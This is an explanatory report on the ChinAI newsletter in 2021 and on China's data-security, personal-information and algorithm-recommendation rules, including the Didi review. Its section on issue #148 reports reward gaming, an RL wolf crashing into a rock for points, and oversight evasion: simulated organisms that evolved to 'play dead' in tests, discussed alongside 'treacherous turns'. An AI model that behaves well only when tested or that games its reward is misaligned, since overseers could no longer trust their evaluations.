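# The ChinAI newsletter in 2021 and China's regulation of data, platforms and algorithms

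## How the ChinAI newsletter worked in 2021

ChinAI is an email newsletter in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding publishes English translations of Chinese writing on artificial intelligence. Ding started it in 2018 and was still sending it out in 2026. In 2021, China passed two laws on data, disciplined several of its largest internet companies and drafted rules for the algorithms that choose which videos, news items or goods a user sees. Ding covered some of this and left other parts to fellow translators, largely because of how he chose his texts.

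### Ding and his premise

Ding moved from Shanghai to Iowa City at the age of three, kept up his Chinese in weekend classes and later went to Oxford on a Rhodes Scholarship. He told the story of ChinAI in McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, an interview from shortly before the newsletter's third anniversary. A new research group at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), was looking for interns, preferably ones who knew Chinese. Ding joined and, while working on a report on China's AI development, found a 500-page book on China's AI strategy by the internet company Tencent and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which few Western analysts had read. He translated chapters and emailed them to about ten friends, and the emails grew into ChinAI. By 2021 he was a doctoral student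 in international relations at Oxford and a researcher at GovAI, and he held a fellowship at Stanford for part of the year.

CAICT is one of four state bodies that come up often in writing about Chinese AI policy in 2021. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the internet regulator, and Digital Watch's *China's attempts to regulate AI* ranks it as the country's most influential regulator of AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) leads on industrial uses of AI, co-signs the CAC's AI regulations and does much of the technical work behind them, according to Matt Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* CAICT is a think tank under MIIT that works on testing and certification, and it published a white paper on trustworthy AI in 2021. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) had a major part in China's early AI plans and led on some of the "soft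 law" (guidance without legal force).

In a mission statement that appears in Newsletterly's *Jeffrey Ding*, Ding wrote that journalists and China specialists were useful, but that on many questions "the people with the most knowledge and insight are Chinese people themselves", writing in Chinese. Few people outside China read their work. Chinese outlets, by contrast, translated and analysed breakthroughs by DeepMind or OpenAI, two leading Western AI laboratories, within a day or two, Ding observed in an article for the news site TechNode. He called this asymmetry the whole bet behind the newsletter, and told his interviewer at the McKinsey Global Institute, "Once that asymmetry is gone, there's no use for me."

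He thought the gap was already closing a little. The groups he named as helping to close it included the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University that appended pages of translated excerpts to its reports, and DigiChina, a translation project at the think tank New America that later moved to Stanford. ChinAI's work overlapped with DigiChina's. In 2018 ChinAI published part of a lecture on AI that the computer scientist Tan Tieniu had given to the standing committee of China's legislature. The translators then translated the rest, and DigiChina published the full lecture as Tan (2018), *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*.

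### What an issue contained

A typical issue in 2021 opened with a one-line greeting and an appeal for subscriptions. The feature translation followed. Ding explained where the Chinese text came from, picked out and commented on its main points, and linked to a full English version. The issue ended with "Four to Forward", a list of four recommended readings that he marked "must-read" or "should-read", most of them in English and by other people. Anyone who uses the archive as evidence needs to distinguish these readings from the feature translations, because inclusion in the list means only that Ding thought a text worth reading.

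Many of his features came from Chinese technology media such as xinzhiyuan, Leiphone and jiqizhixin, though he also translated government white papers and blog posts. He did much of his reading on WeChat, a messaging app where Chinese publications run public accounts. His test of whether someone was really informed about a Chinese topic was to ask them to name five WeChat accounts they regularly followed on it.

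Ding usually looked for articles to translate that had a very high ratio of importance to "boringness", as he put it in ChinAI's *Alibaba's AI Lab Fizzles Out*. One example is an article on knife factories that he described to the McKinsey Global Institute. Leading Chinese manufacturers had defect rates of about 1 percent, compared with 0.2 or 0.3 percent for similar products in Germany, South Korea or Switzerland, and cameras with image-recognition software might narrow the gap. He called this "unsexy AI" and thought it was as important as facial recognition.

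The newsletter still covered a wide range of topics. In January 2021, Ding translated a more gossipy piece on the closure of Alibaba's AI labs (issue #126). Alibaba called the closure a restructuring, but Ding took it as further proof that Western observers overrate Chinese AI. In March, *China's Tech Industry and Carbon Neutrality* (issue #136) covered a Leiphone article on the industry's emissions, which found that Chinese companies were behind American ones in setting clear dates for carbon neutrality.

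### Money and contributors

Paying and non-paying subscribers received the same issues. In a 2019 issue, *My Challenge to Bill Bishop and the Gatekeepers*, Ding had suggested a $16 monthly subscription that would work as a tip and buy no exclusive content. His reasons were that free newsletters maintain a public commons where everyone can take part in the debate, and that tipping suited a newsletter about Chinese online writing because Chinese readers commonly reward online writers that way. He also planned to give a tenth of the proceeds to GiveWell, a charity evaluator.

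Until then, outside contributors had been unpaid. By the summer of 2021, the appeal at the top of each issue said that subscriptions also paid for contributors' work. Some contributors translated whole articles with Ding, while others helped with difficult passages, as Zixian Ma did with the technical parts of the wolf article described below. Ding told McKinsey that he wanted more people to have ownership of the newsletter, partly to make it sustainable.

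ChinAI had about 8,500 readers at the time of that interview. When issue #184 marked its fourth birthday in 2022, it had over 10,000 subscribers, of whom more than 180, or a little under 2 percent, paid. At the price Ding first proposed, 180 subscribers would bring in $2,880 a month before fees, which might pay for some translators' time but would hardly pay for a staff.

### Issue #148: the wolf that stopped hunting

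The March issue on carbon neutrality also contained the first hint of what became one of Ding's favourite features. Under Four to Forward, he recommended a CSET paper on AI safety by Tim Rudner and Helen Toner, which uses "specification" to mean defining a system's goal so that its behaviour matches its operator's intentions. He also listed a Chinese article about a computer game that had just gone viral, in which an AI-controlled wolf killed itself on a rock rather than chase sheep. At that point he could report only that the rock "somehow" gave more points than catching no sheep.

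In the summer he translated the article, which came from xinzhiyuan. The figures here are from ChinAI issue #148, *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*. The designers trained the wolves by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that have earned it more points. A wolf gained 10 points for catching a sheep, and lost 1 point for running into a rock and 0.1 points for every second without a catch. After 20,000 rounds of training, the designers found that the wolves were getting worse at hunting.

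The arithmetic explains why. A chase that lasts t seconds and fails costs 0.1 × t points, while an immediate crash costs 1 point. The two are equal at ten seconds, and beyond that a failed chase is the more expensive. Now suppose that the wolf catches its sheep with probability p, and that a chase takes T seconds either way. Hunting brings 10p − 0.1T points on average, and it beats the crash only if

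p > (T − 10) / 100.

A 30-second chase is worthwhile only if the wolf succeeds more than one time in five. An untrained wolf blundering around the field will probably succeed less often than that, so the rock is its better option. Once it learns to head for the rock, it meets fewer sheep and has fewer chances to find out what a sheep is worth.

Ding's subtitle called the system "misspecified", which is too strong in one respect. A wolf certain of its catch scores higher by hunting than by crashing as long as the hunt takes less than 110 seconds, so the points do reward a competent hunter for doing what the designers wanted. One of the designers, who goes by the name Sdust, blamed too little training, and the wolf did learn to catch sheep after more rounds. Still, the designers gave the wolf a reason to crash by making the penalty so small. With a 10-point penalty, crashing into the rock would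 have been better than a failed chase only if the chase lasted more than 100 seconds.

Most of the reactions that Ding translated from Weibo, China's main microblogging site, were from people who saw their own working lives in the wolf, and had little to do with reward functions. One user compared the sheep to promotions and bonuses that never come, and the rock to *tangping* ("lying flat"), slang for young people's refusal to work overtime in an overly competitive society.

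A more technical thread on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, collected 28 cases of AI systems behaving in unexpected ways. In one, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from replicating too fast. He paused the simulation after each mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and "play dead" there. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs to make it harder to detect, the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication, and some escaped deletion.

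Ding had found the thread through *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021), an English-language blog post on the worry that an AI system might behave well only while people are testing it. He was often asked whether people in China talk about technical AI safety, and he used the episode to answer that they do and that the discussion had gone viral. He was right that they do, but the translated posts don't fully support the claim that the safety discussion went viral. Judging by them, what spread so widely was mainly a joke about burnout.

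### Issue #144: Bob Work and the jokes about AI

A few weeks earlier, Ding had used a feature translation to dispute a claim by Bob Work, once the Pentagon's second-ranking official and later vice chair of a US government commission on AI and national security. Work had said in April that everyone who goes to China comes back talking about its citizens' optimism about AI, whereas films and books had made Americans wary. He added that he had never been to China. In ChinAI's *Artificial Challenged Intelligence [人工智障]*, Ding first looked for evidence supporting Work's claim and found some in the 2019 World Risk Poll. The poll included more than 3,700 face-to-face interviews in China, and only 9 percent of Chinese respondents expected intelligent machines to do mostly harm over the next twenty years.

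He then listed the weaknesses of that figure. The pollsters had left out Xinjiang and Tibet, about 5 percent of the population, and a fifth of the Chinese sample had answered "don't know", far more than in the American sample. Other polls gave different results. In a survey by Gallup and Northeastern University, 77 percent of Americans were positive about the effect of AI on work and life over the next ten years. When Kostka and colleagues asked about facial recognition by private companies, 17 percent of Chinese respondents supported it, compared with 30 percent of Americans.

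The feature translation was a collection of jokes by a humour blogger with more than 30 million followers on Weibo. Its title plays on the Chinese term for AI, which shares a character meaning wisdom with the word for intellectual disability. In one picture, a surveillance system flags a face in a bus advertisement as a suspected lawbreaker. In another, a school's new facial recognition system labels a dog a "stranger", and in the caption, the dog is banned from the school for good.

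Jokes of this kind show that Chinese internet users notice AI's failures and enjoy them. They are weak evidence of how many people are optimistic, since someone can laugh at a camera that mistakes an advertisement for a pedestrian and still expect good things of the technology. Ding wrote that he did not know which public was more optimistic, and he objected to sweeping claims made without a careful look at the evidence.

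Later surveys support Work's view. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford's AI Index for 2026, in which more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents, but fewer than 45 percent of Americans, see AI as more beneficial than harmful. Opinion may have changed considerably since 2021, so this does not settle who was right then, but a reader who concluded from the issue that the gap was a myth would have been misled.

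### One editor and "slow news"

Ding largely chose the texts himself, though contributors helped to translate and readers sent corrections. One reader spotted a wrongly transliterated name in the Alibaba issue. Ding's habits left gaps, and in ChinAI's *Resistance in an Algorithmic Society* he admitted that he had mistakenly neglected discussions on the social platform Douban. He was also drawn to pieces that had already found a large audience in China, and sometimes gave their view counts. These counts measure how many people opened an article, not whether they agreed with it or how typical its author was.

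In the 2019 issue that proposed the tipping model, Ding complained that the study of China depended on a single gate, Bill Bishop's newsletter Sinocism. He called for more gates, including ChinAI, and more diverse gatekeepers. Three years later, as his own list passed 10,000 subscribers, he applied the same criticism to himself, warning in ChinAI #184 that newsletters "dominated by a singular (often male) voice" could do harm if they grew too big.

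In the same issue he described his work as "slow news" on unglamorous topics that, by design, do not attract the masses. Some of it was still timely, and the Alibaba and carbon features each followed events of the week before. But the jokes dated from January and reached his readers in the summer, and the wolf took about as long. A delay of months does not hurt a joke, but it is a real drawback with draft regulations, which are open for comment only briefly. DigiChina was quicker there, and in 2019 it had translated two sets of AI principles within a day.

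Ding's four favourites, listed in #184, were the jokes, the wolf, a story about young people resisting algorithms and a white paper on computing power. None is the text of a law or regulation. When the CAC published its draft rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, he sent his readers to DigiChina for the full translation.

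## The data laws and the action against Ant and Didi

Between November 2020 and July 2022, Chinese regulators halted Ant Group's share offering, which would have been the world's largest, imposed a record antitrust fine on Alibaba and ordered app stores to drop Didi, the country's dominant ride-hailing app. Different agencies acted in each case, under different laws, though commentators often describe the events as a single crackdown on technology companies. The Ant case was about financial regulation and the Alibaba case about antitrust. Data security was the official ground only in the Didi case, which was still open when the two data laws of 2021 took effect.

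### Ant and Alibaba

Ant is the financial affiliate of Alibaba. By 2020 it was arranging small loans for hundreds of millions of people and businesses, and it planned to sell shares in early November. *After Didi Fiasco, China Imposes Cybersecurity Reviews on Foreign IPOs* (Lemert and Runde, 2021) puts the offering at $37 billion. On 24 October, Ant's founder, Jack Ma, told a financial conference in Shanghai that China's state banks had a "pawn shop" mentality. On 2 November, four financial regulators summoned him and published draft rules on small loans. The next day the Shanghai Stock Exchange halted the listing, citing changes in the regulatory environment.

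Zhang (2021), in *Agility Over Stability*, argues that the conflict behind the halt predated the speech and was mainly about financial risk. Many Western reports instead treated the halt as a punishment for the speech. The central bank had been drafting stricter rules for companies like Ant since 2018. According to Ant's own filing, banks put up almost 98 percent of the money for the loans, and Ant did not bear the risk of default. The draft rules would require a lender like Ant to fund at least 30 percent of each joint loan. Ant would then need about fifteen times as much capital for the same business, which would make the company worth much less. Regulators therefore had a reason to act before investors bought the shares, regardless of the speech. The speech may still have mattered, since the Wall Street Journal reported that Xi Jinping personally stopped the listing.

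The antitrust regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, issued draft guidelines for platform companies about a week later. In April 2021 it fined Alibaba £2.09 billion, which Zhao describes as the highest fine under China's antitrust law. The fine was for keeping merchants on Alibaba's platform from selling on rival ones, not for Alibaba's handling of personal data.

### The Data Security Law

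The Standing Committee of China's legislature passed the Data Security Law on 10 June 2021, and it came into force on 1 September. This account follows DigiChina's English translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). The law covers any record of information, electronic or not, and all handling of it, from collection to disclosure. It also applies to activities abroad that harm China's security, the public interest or the rights of Chinese citizens and organisations.

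It works mainly by requiring authorities to grade data by its importance to the economy and society, and by the harm that would follow if someone altered, destroyed, leaked or misused it. The strictest controls apply to "core national data", which concerns national security, the "lifelines" of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. An organisation that handles "important data", a wider class, must put named people and a management body in charge of the data's security, assess the risks periodically and send the results to the authorities. It must also follow special rules before sending the data out of the country.

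The law does not define "important data". Each region and government department is to draw up its own catalogue, with national coordination, so a company could not be sure of its duties until the relevant catalogue existed. *China's 2021 Data Security Law* (Kokas, 2021) also warns that if regions and industries each decide how to enforce the law, their agencies may start competing with each other.

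Article 24 provides for a security review of any data activity that affects or may affect national security, and makes the decision final. Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021) points out that a company has no remedy in China against the decision, and that the law sets out no procedure for the review.

Article 35 requires Chinese police and state security agencies to go through "strict approval procedures" when they need data to investigate a crime or protect national security, and it requires companies to cooperate. Article 36 forbids anyone to give data stored in mainland China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without the approval of the Chinese authorities. The fine for handing over data without approval can reach 5 million yuan if the consequences are serious. A Chinese company with shares in New York could therefore face an American order to produce documents that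 Chinese law forbids it to hand over.

These sums are small for a large platform company. The highest fixed fine in the law is 10 million yuan, for violations involving core national data that endanger the country's sovereignty, security or development interests. The power to suspend a company's business or revoke its licence is a much more serious threat.

The law also commits the state to the free flow of data and to a digital economy built on data. Jamestown Foundation's *Rapidly Implementing a Chinese Data Security Regime* cites the law professor Xu Ke, who saw free flow as limited by an equally important aim, secure flow. The Didi case was an early sign that security would come first.

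### Didi's listing and the review

Didi's shares began trading on the New York Stock Exchange on 30 June 2021. The company raised $4.4 billion, the most a Chinese company had raised in the United States since Alibaba in 2014. Regulators had reportedly warned Didi to wait. According to a Wall Street Journal story in The Wire China's news roundup, Didi gave Beijing the impression that it would, but told its bankers in New York that it had a green light. Didi maintained that it had not known a crackdown was coming.

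On 2 July, the CAC's Cybersecurity Review Office announced a review of Didi and stopped it from registering new users. The order to remove the app from app stores came two days later, as a headline in The Wire China's *The Daily Roundup* (2021) shows, although some accounts treat the two steps as one. On 5 July the office opened reviews of Yunmanman and Huochebang, two apps from Full Truck Alliance that match lorry drivers with freight, and of the recruitment app BOSS Zhipin. By 7 July Didi's market value had fallen from $70 billion to $57 billion, and on 9 July regulators ordered the removal of 25 more apps linked to the company.

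The Data Security Law was not yet in force, so the office could not use it. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the office relied on the National Security Law, the Cybersecurity Law and the 2020 Cybersecurity Review Measures. The measures required operators of "critical information infrastructure" to go through a security review when they bought network products and services. According to China Focus' *Didi and China's Data Regulation* (2021), regulators treated Didi as such an operator because it held so much geographic, economic and personal data. But Didi had got into trouble by selling shares, and the measures had no rule on foreign listings.

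Within days, regulators proposed amending the measures to require a cybersecurity review of any company with more than one million users before it listed abroad. Reviewers would consider the risk that foreign governments might use the company's data maliciously. The amended measures came into force on 15 February 2022. China has about a billion internet users, so almost any consumer app big enough to interest American investors would exceed the threshold.

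### The Personal Information Protection Law

The Data Security Law is mainly about the harm data can do to the country, while the Personal Information Protection Law is about the people the data describe. The latter was passed on 20 August 2021 and took effect on 1 November. English versions include China Justice Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of China* (2021).

Under Article 13, an organisation needs a legal ground to handle someone's data. The usual one is consent, which the person must give voluntarily and with full knowledge, and can later withdraw. An organisation can do without consent if it needs the data for a contract with the person, for managing its staff, for a legal duty or in an emergency that threatens health or property. It can also use data within reasonable limits for news reporting in the public interest, or when the person has already made the data public.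 Unlike European law, the Chinese law does not accept a company's "legitimate interests" as a ground, so Chinese companies depend more heavily on consent.

Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, meaning data that could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property if leaked or misused. This includes fingerprints and face scans, religious beliefs, medical records, bank accounts, records of a person's movements and any data about children under 14. A company needs a specific purpose and a real need for such data, and if it relies on consent, it must ask for it separately. A ride-hailing company records where its passengers go, so much of its ordinary business falls under these rules.

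Article 24 requires automated decisions based on personal data to be transparent and fair. Companies may not use them to give customers unreasonably different prices or other terms. A company that uses them for marketing or to choose what people see must also offer a version that ignores their personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. When an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse to have the decision made by a computer alone.

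The rule on prices addressed a common complaint in China, that apps charged some customers more after working out what they would pay. Zhao reports that in July 2021, a month before the law passed, a court in Zhejiang ruled for a customer, Ms Hu, who had sued the travel site Ctrip over a biased algorithm. The law does not define "unreasonably" in the article on pricing, though a discount for new customers is presumably acceptable. The CAC also addressed pricing in its draft algorithm provisions, a week after the law passed.

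The law also applies to state bodies, but much more loosely. They do not need consent for data that their legal duties require. They normally have to tell people when they handle their data, unless the law requires secrecy or telling them would interfere with those duties. If a state body breaks the rules, its superiors order it to correct the problem and may discipline the officials responsible, whereas a company can face a large fine. In a ChinaFile discussion by Vassallo, the legal scholar Mark Jia agreed that China's privacy laws are meant to keep a broad "exceptional zone" for state surveillance, including intelligence work and policing.

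### The fine of 2022 and later changes

On 21 July 2022, the CAC fined Didi 8 billion yuan (about €1.2 billion). Didi had already withdrawn its shares from New York. Brussee reports in *Didi fine marks new phase in Beijing's rectification of tech sector* that the CAC accused the company of taking nearly twelve million screen captures from users' phones and storing millions of ID numbers without encryption.

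The CAC emphasised violations of the Personal Information Protection Law, which had taken effect four months after the review began. That law allows much larger fines than the older laws, up to 5 percent of the previous year's revenue for serious violations. Didi's fine was more than 4 percent and about 800 times the highest fixed fine in the Data Security Law.

Brussee doubts that the CAC had the power to impose the fine. He reads the law as making the CAC only a coordinator, and argues that it could act alone because it had turned the protection of personal data into a matter of national security. His reading of the law seems too strict. Article 60 gives the CAC a coordinating role but also makes it one of the departments responsible for protecting personal information, and Article 66 allows those departments to issue fines.

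Both data laws were still in force in February 2026, according to Duan (2026) in *China AI Note*. The legislative tracker NPC Observer lists the 2021 text as current on its page *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*. Regulators have added detail through subordinate rules. According to Inside Privacy, rules on compliance audits took effect on 1 May 2025, and an organisation that handles the data of a million or more people must now report who its personal information protection officer is. The older Cybersecurity Law, one of the grounds for the Didi review, was amended with effect from 1 January 2026.

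### Why regulators acted against Didi

In July 2021 the CAC said its review of Didi was meant to prevent risks to national data security and to protect national security and the public interest. Many observers suspected other motives. The Internet Governance Project, for example, described the review as another strong action to subordinate a major private platform.

The timing gives this reading some support, since Didi had reportedly disregarded the regulator's wishes and the review began two days after the listing. The CAC is also an organ of the Communist Party, under a commission led by Xi. Brussee notes that it does not have to follow the disclosure rules for state bodies, and that it released unusually little about the case. But if the aim was to humble powerful companies, Full Truck Alliance and BOSS Zhipin were odd choices for the next reviews. Both were far smaller than Tencent or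 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but like Didi they had recently listed in the United States. Regulators had also reportedly pressed the audio platform Ximalaya to list in Hong Kong instead of the US. They seem to have been concerned mainly about companies taking large stores of Chinese data to American markets, and less about private power in general.

Zou Xiaodong of the China Academy of Information Security, whom Lemert and Runde quote, gave a more benign explanation. He saw the action as a natural result of China's maturing rules on data, and thought it was neither sudden nor related to the separation of the American and Chinese economies. The rules had been in preparation for years, and there were real reasons to worry that Didi's data could reveal patterns useful to a foreign intelligence service. A study published in 2015 had used the data to compare traffic at government agencies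 in Beijing on two hot July days, and found that the Ministry of Public Security was the busiest.

Zou's account is less convincing on the timing. According to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator*, the Didi review was the first cybersecurity review the CAC had launched, and the rule on foreign listings appeared only after Didi had listed. If the system had been mature, the rule would have come first. The case is also hard to separate from relations with the United States. In December 2020, President Trump signed a law to remove foreign companies from American exchanges if US regulators could not inspect their audits. Brussee thinks the CAC was worried that US law enforcement agencies could force Didi to hand over data about Chinese citizens.

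Zhang's theory explains why China had no such rule in time. Top leaders have power but little time or expertise, so they leave most decisions to specialised agencies. While national policy favours growth, those agencies avoid confronting successful companies, which lobby the leadership and exploit gaps between regulators. Censorship mutes public complaints, so the leaders learn of problems late. When a crisis approaches, the leaders order a campaign, and every agency rushes to show results, with little restraint from courts or procedures. Zhang compares this to "bang-bang control" in engineering, where a controller switches abruptly between two states, as a simple thermostat does.

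In its annual work report in May 2020, the government still promised a tolerant approach to platform companies. Fourteen months later, the CAC opened reviews of four apps, including Didi, within four days. Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden University, commented on the campaign in Lincoln Daily News' *China's powerful internet regulator flexes muscles with Didi probe*. He thought conditions were right for action against these companies, and that the CAC was acting over both "turf" and "substance".

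The theory explains less well why the CAC chose Didi. Zhang gives four reasons why Ant became the turning point: the leaders' fear of financial instability, opposition from state banks, Ant's repeated use of gaps between regulators, and the central bank's persistent push for stricter rules. The first two have no obvious counterpart in Didi's case. Because the theory allows for both lax and harsh regulation, it is also hard to refute unless it can predict when one will give way to the other. It does explain the speed and force of the action, but the worry about data reaching the United States better explains the choice of target.

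Neither explains why the CAC justified its review by national security but presented the fine mainly as a defence of users' privacy. Jia (2024), in *Authoritarian Privacy*, suggests a reason. He accepts that China passed privacy laws partly to help its digital economy, its influence abroad and its national security, but argues that they also strengthen the Party's legitimacy by letting the leadership appear as the people's protector against intrusive companies and local officials. The CAC's public condemnation of Didi's "despicable" violations served that purpose well.

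### What ChinAI carried

A search found no 2021 ChinAI issues on either data law, the Ant and Didi cases or the Alibaba fine. DigiChina, however, translated both laws and the announcement of the Didi review, and its *Knowledge Base* (2021) links to earlier drafts of the Personal Information Protection Law. ChinaTalk, another newsletter, translated an essay on the Didi case by the internet scholar Fang Xingdong in *DiDi's Troubles, Tweets of the Week*. Fang argued that Chinese internet companies had grown up in a Wild West and now had a debt of "compliance" to repay.

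ChinAI did cover the strategic thinking behind such worries four months before Didi's listing. The feature translation in issue #134, *Weaponized Interdependence in Chinese cyberstrategy discussions*, is an essay by Xu Xiujun, a research fellow at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The essay came from *China Information Security*, an influential journal on cybersecurity and internet governance.

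Xu's argument closely follows a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abe Newman. They argued that money and information tend to pass through a few central points, so globalisation does not spread power widely. A state with legal authority over such a point, and suitable institutions at home, can exploit it by watching what goes through, which they call the "panopticon effect", or by cutting off its adversaries, which they call the "chokepoint effect". One of their examples is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, which the United States and Europe used to reinforce sanctions on Iran. Xu uses the same example and calls the two effects "oversight" and "blocking".

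He argues that China, unlike Iran, can build central points of its own and "counterattack" if the United States uses its networks as a weapon. As a deterrent, he recommends that China seek breakthroughs in chips, operating systems, quantum communications and satellite navigation, and a larger role in setting technical standards, since it accounts for less than 1 percent of those issued by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). An article that Ding recommended in the same issue suggests that China was far from having such a deterrent in at least one field. The only mainland Chinese company among the ten leading suppliers of ready-made chip designs had 1.8 percent of the market.

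Xu does not mention share listings, and a single essay cannot show what the CAC was thinking. But his argument applies quite directly to Didi, because the New York Stock Exchange is also a central point in a global network. American regulators can demand information from companies listed there and threaten to delist those that refuse. The Data Security Law's limits on foreign requests for data defend against such demands. The review of foreign listings goes further by letting Beijing keep a company off the exchange.

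## The draft rules on recommendation algorithms

On 27 August 2021, a week after the Personal Information Protection Law passed, the CAC published draft rules on recommendation algorithms and invited comments until 26 September. The same day, DigiChina published *Experts Examine China’s Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), in which three specialists discussed the draft. One of them, Helen Toner of CSET, thought China was breaking new ground by writing rules specifically for such systems.

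A recommendation algorithm chooses what to show a user, and in what order, when there is too much material for anyone to look through. A short-video app records how a person reacts to each clip, then plays the clip it estimates will best hold that person's attention. The reaction to that clip affects the next choice. Toner's example was Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Its algorithm uses data on which videos people watch and for how long, which accounts they follow and which links they click.

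Toner, Creemers and Webster (2021) translated all 30 articles of the draft in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*. The definition in Article 2 covers search filters, programs that generate content and programs that dispatch work, as well as video feeds. The rules therefore applied to food delivery companies that assigned orders by algorithm, even if they never recommended a restaurant, and to ride-hailing companies like Didi.

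### What the draft required

Article 6 required companies to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy". Huld (2021), in *China's Sweeping Recommendation Algorithm Regulations in Effect from March 1*, takes this to mean largely patriotic, family-friendly content that follows the Party line. Article 11 specified where such content should appear, including front pages, trending searches and pop-up windows. Rogier Creemers, the second specialist in the forum, pointed out that Chinese censors had long removed content and propagandists had long produced their own. He saw the draft rules as the CAC's first comprehensive attempt to control which content people see first.

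The draft also barred companies from using algorithms to manipulate trending lists or influence public opinion (Article 13), but required them to intervene by hand and promote approved content in the same lists (Article 11). In effect, the CAC objected to manipulation only when companies did it for their own purposes.

Article 15 required companies to offer users either recommendations that ignored their personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. Users could also choose, revise or delete the tags, or keywords, in their profiles. Anyone who believed that an algorithm had a major influence on their rights and interests could demand an explanation and a remedy. Toner described the rule on tags as a right to "see, edit, and delete" them. The article does not mention seeing tags, though users would probably need to see them to delete them.

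She doubted that the tags would give people much control over an app like Douyin, because they are only a small part of how its algorithm works. Someone who deletes the tag "football" may have watched forty football clips to the end, and the algorithm can still use that record. Showing people the whole record would not help much either, since the data TikTok already let users download was in practice a spreadsheet with thousands of rows. She also expected the right to an explanation to be hard to enforce, because methods for explaining such algorithms were immature. The remaining option was to turn personalisation off, and she could not imagine many people doing so on an app they enjoyed mainly for its recommendations.

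Article 8 prohibited algorithms that lead users into addiction or "high-value consumption", and Article 16 added protections for minors. Toner asked how this fitted with an app built to keep people watching. The draft set no threshold for addiction, such as a number of hours a day, so much would depend on how regulators interpreted it.

Services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities" also had to register with the CAC within ten working days of starting up (Article 20). They had to report the algorithm's type and purpose and submit their own assessment of it. Article 21 required the CAC to accept any complete filing. The CAC would therefore learn which algorithms existed and who ran them, but companies did not have to show that their algorithms were safe in order to register. Separate articles provided for security assessments and inspections.

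The draft rules did not apply to algorithms that government bodies use. Creemers saw the same leniency towards the state in the Personal Information Protection Law.

### A rider and a shopper

Creemers noted that the plight of delivery riders had become prominent in Chinese media in the months before the draft. Article 17 required companies to "establish and perfect" their algorithms for assigning orders, paying workers and setting their hours, and to protect workers' rights and interests. It set no minimum delivery time or maximum working day. It also gave no explicit claim to a rider who, for example, lost pay for arriving late after the restaurant took 20 of the 30 minutes the app allowed.

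A rider could read the algorithm's basic principles, which Article 14 required the company to publish, and complain through the channel that Article 26 required. He could also try to demand an explanation under Article 15, but that article refers to "users" and the draft deals with workers separately, so the company might reply that he was not a user. The Personal Information Protection Law's article on automated decisions probably gave him a better case, because that law protects individuals in general. Turning the algorithm off would not help him, because the company would then have to stop providing the service, which supplies his orders.

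A shopper who suspected that new customers paid less for the hotel she booked every month was in a better position, at least on paper. Paul Triolo of the Paulson Institute, the third specialist in the forum, wrote that people who had bought the same thing before, owned an expensive phone or seemed to have a large budget could end up paying more on Chinese platforms.

Article 18 prohibited "unreasonably differentiated treatment" in prices on the basis of a consumer's tendencies or habits. A traveller booking a hotel room was clearly a user, so she could also delete a tag such as "frequent traveller", turn off personalisation and ask the company for an explanation. Her main problem would be evidence, because she would see only her own price and would need to know what someone else would have paid for the same room at the same moment.

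### From the draft to the final rules

Three days after the comment period ended, Xinhua's *China to tighten regulation of algorithms related to internet information services* (2021) reported that nine agencies had issued a guiding opinion on algorithms, dated 17 September. Tai and Creemers (2021) translated it for DigiChina as *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms*. The agencies, which included the CAC, MIIT, MOST and the Party's Central Propaganda Department, gave themselves about three years to build a system for governing algorithms. They wanted regular monitoring, security assessments, a register and faster work on the rules. The opinion listed no fines and was more a work plan for officials than a set of rules that a rider or shopper could use.

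In it, the agencies demanded that companies set up ethics reviews for science and technology, which probably influenced the final algorithm provisions. Tai and Creemers left this demand out of their English version, but it is in the Chinese original and in Xinhua's report. The August draft of the provisions did not mention such reviews, but Article 7 of the final version requires them.

The CAC approved the final text on 16 November and published it in January 2022 jointly with MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the State Administration for Market Regulation. It took effect on 1 March. For DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), Creemers revised the translation of the draft to match the final text, and Webster summarised the changes. The final text kept the main duties but changed many of the article numbers.

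| Subject | Draft article | Final article | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream values | 6, 11 | 6, 11 | New duty to curb harmful information |
| Addictive design | 8 | 8 | "Excessive" replaces "high-value" consumption |
| Discriminatory tags | 10 | None | Explicit ban removed |
| Turning recommendations off | 15 | 17 | Same choice for users |
| Control of tags | 15 | 17 | Users can choose or delete tags, but no longer revise them |
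| Explanation of major effects | 15 | 17 | Company must explain and bear legal liability; user's right to demand a remedy removed |
| Minors | 16 | 18 | Little change |
| Workers | 17 | 20 | Pay, rest and holidays now named |
| Price discrimination | 18 | 21 | Reference to "fair trading rights" added |
| Registration | 20 | 24 | Ten working days to report changes, up from five |
| Highest general fine | 27 | 31 | 100,000 yuan, up from 30,000 |

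The final provisions also added articles against fake news (13), monopolistic conduct (15) and neglect of older users' needs (19). The explicit mention of rest and pay was an improvement for riders, and Article 22 now required companies to state how long they would take to answer a complaint. But Article 32, like the draft, left violations of the articles on workers and prices to other laws, so the provisions themselves set no fine for underpaying a rider or overcharging a shopper.

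### Enforcement up to 2026

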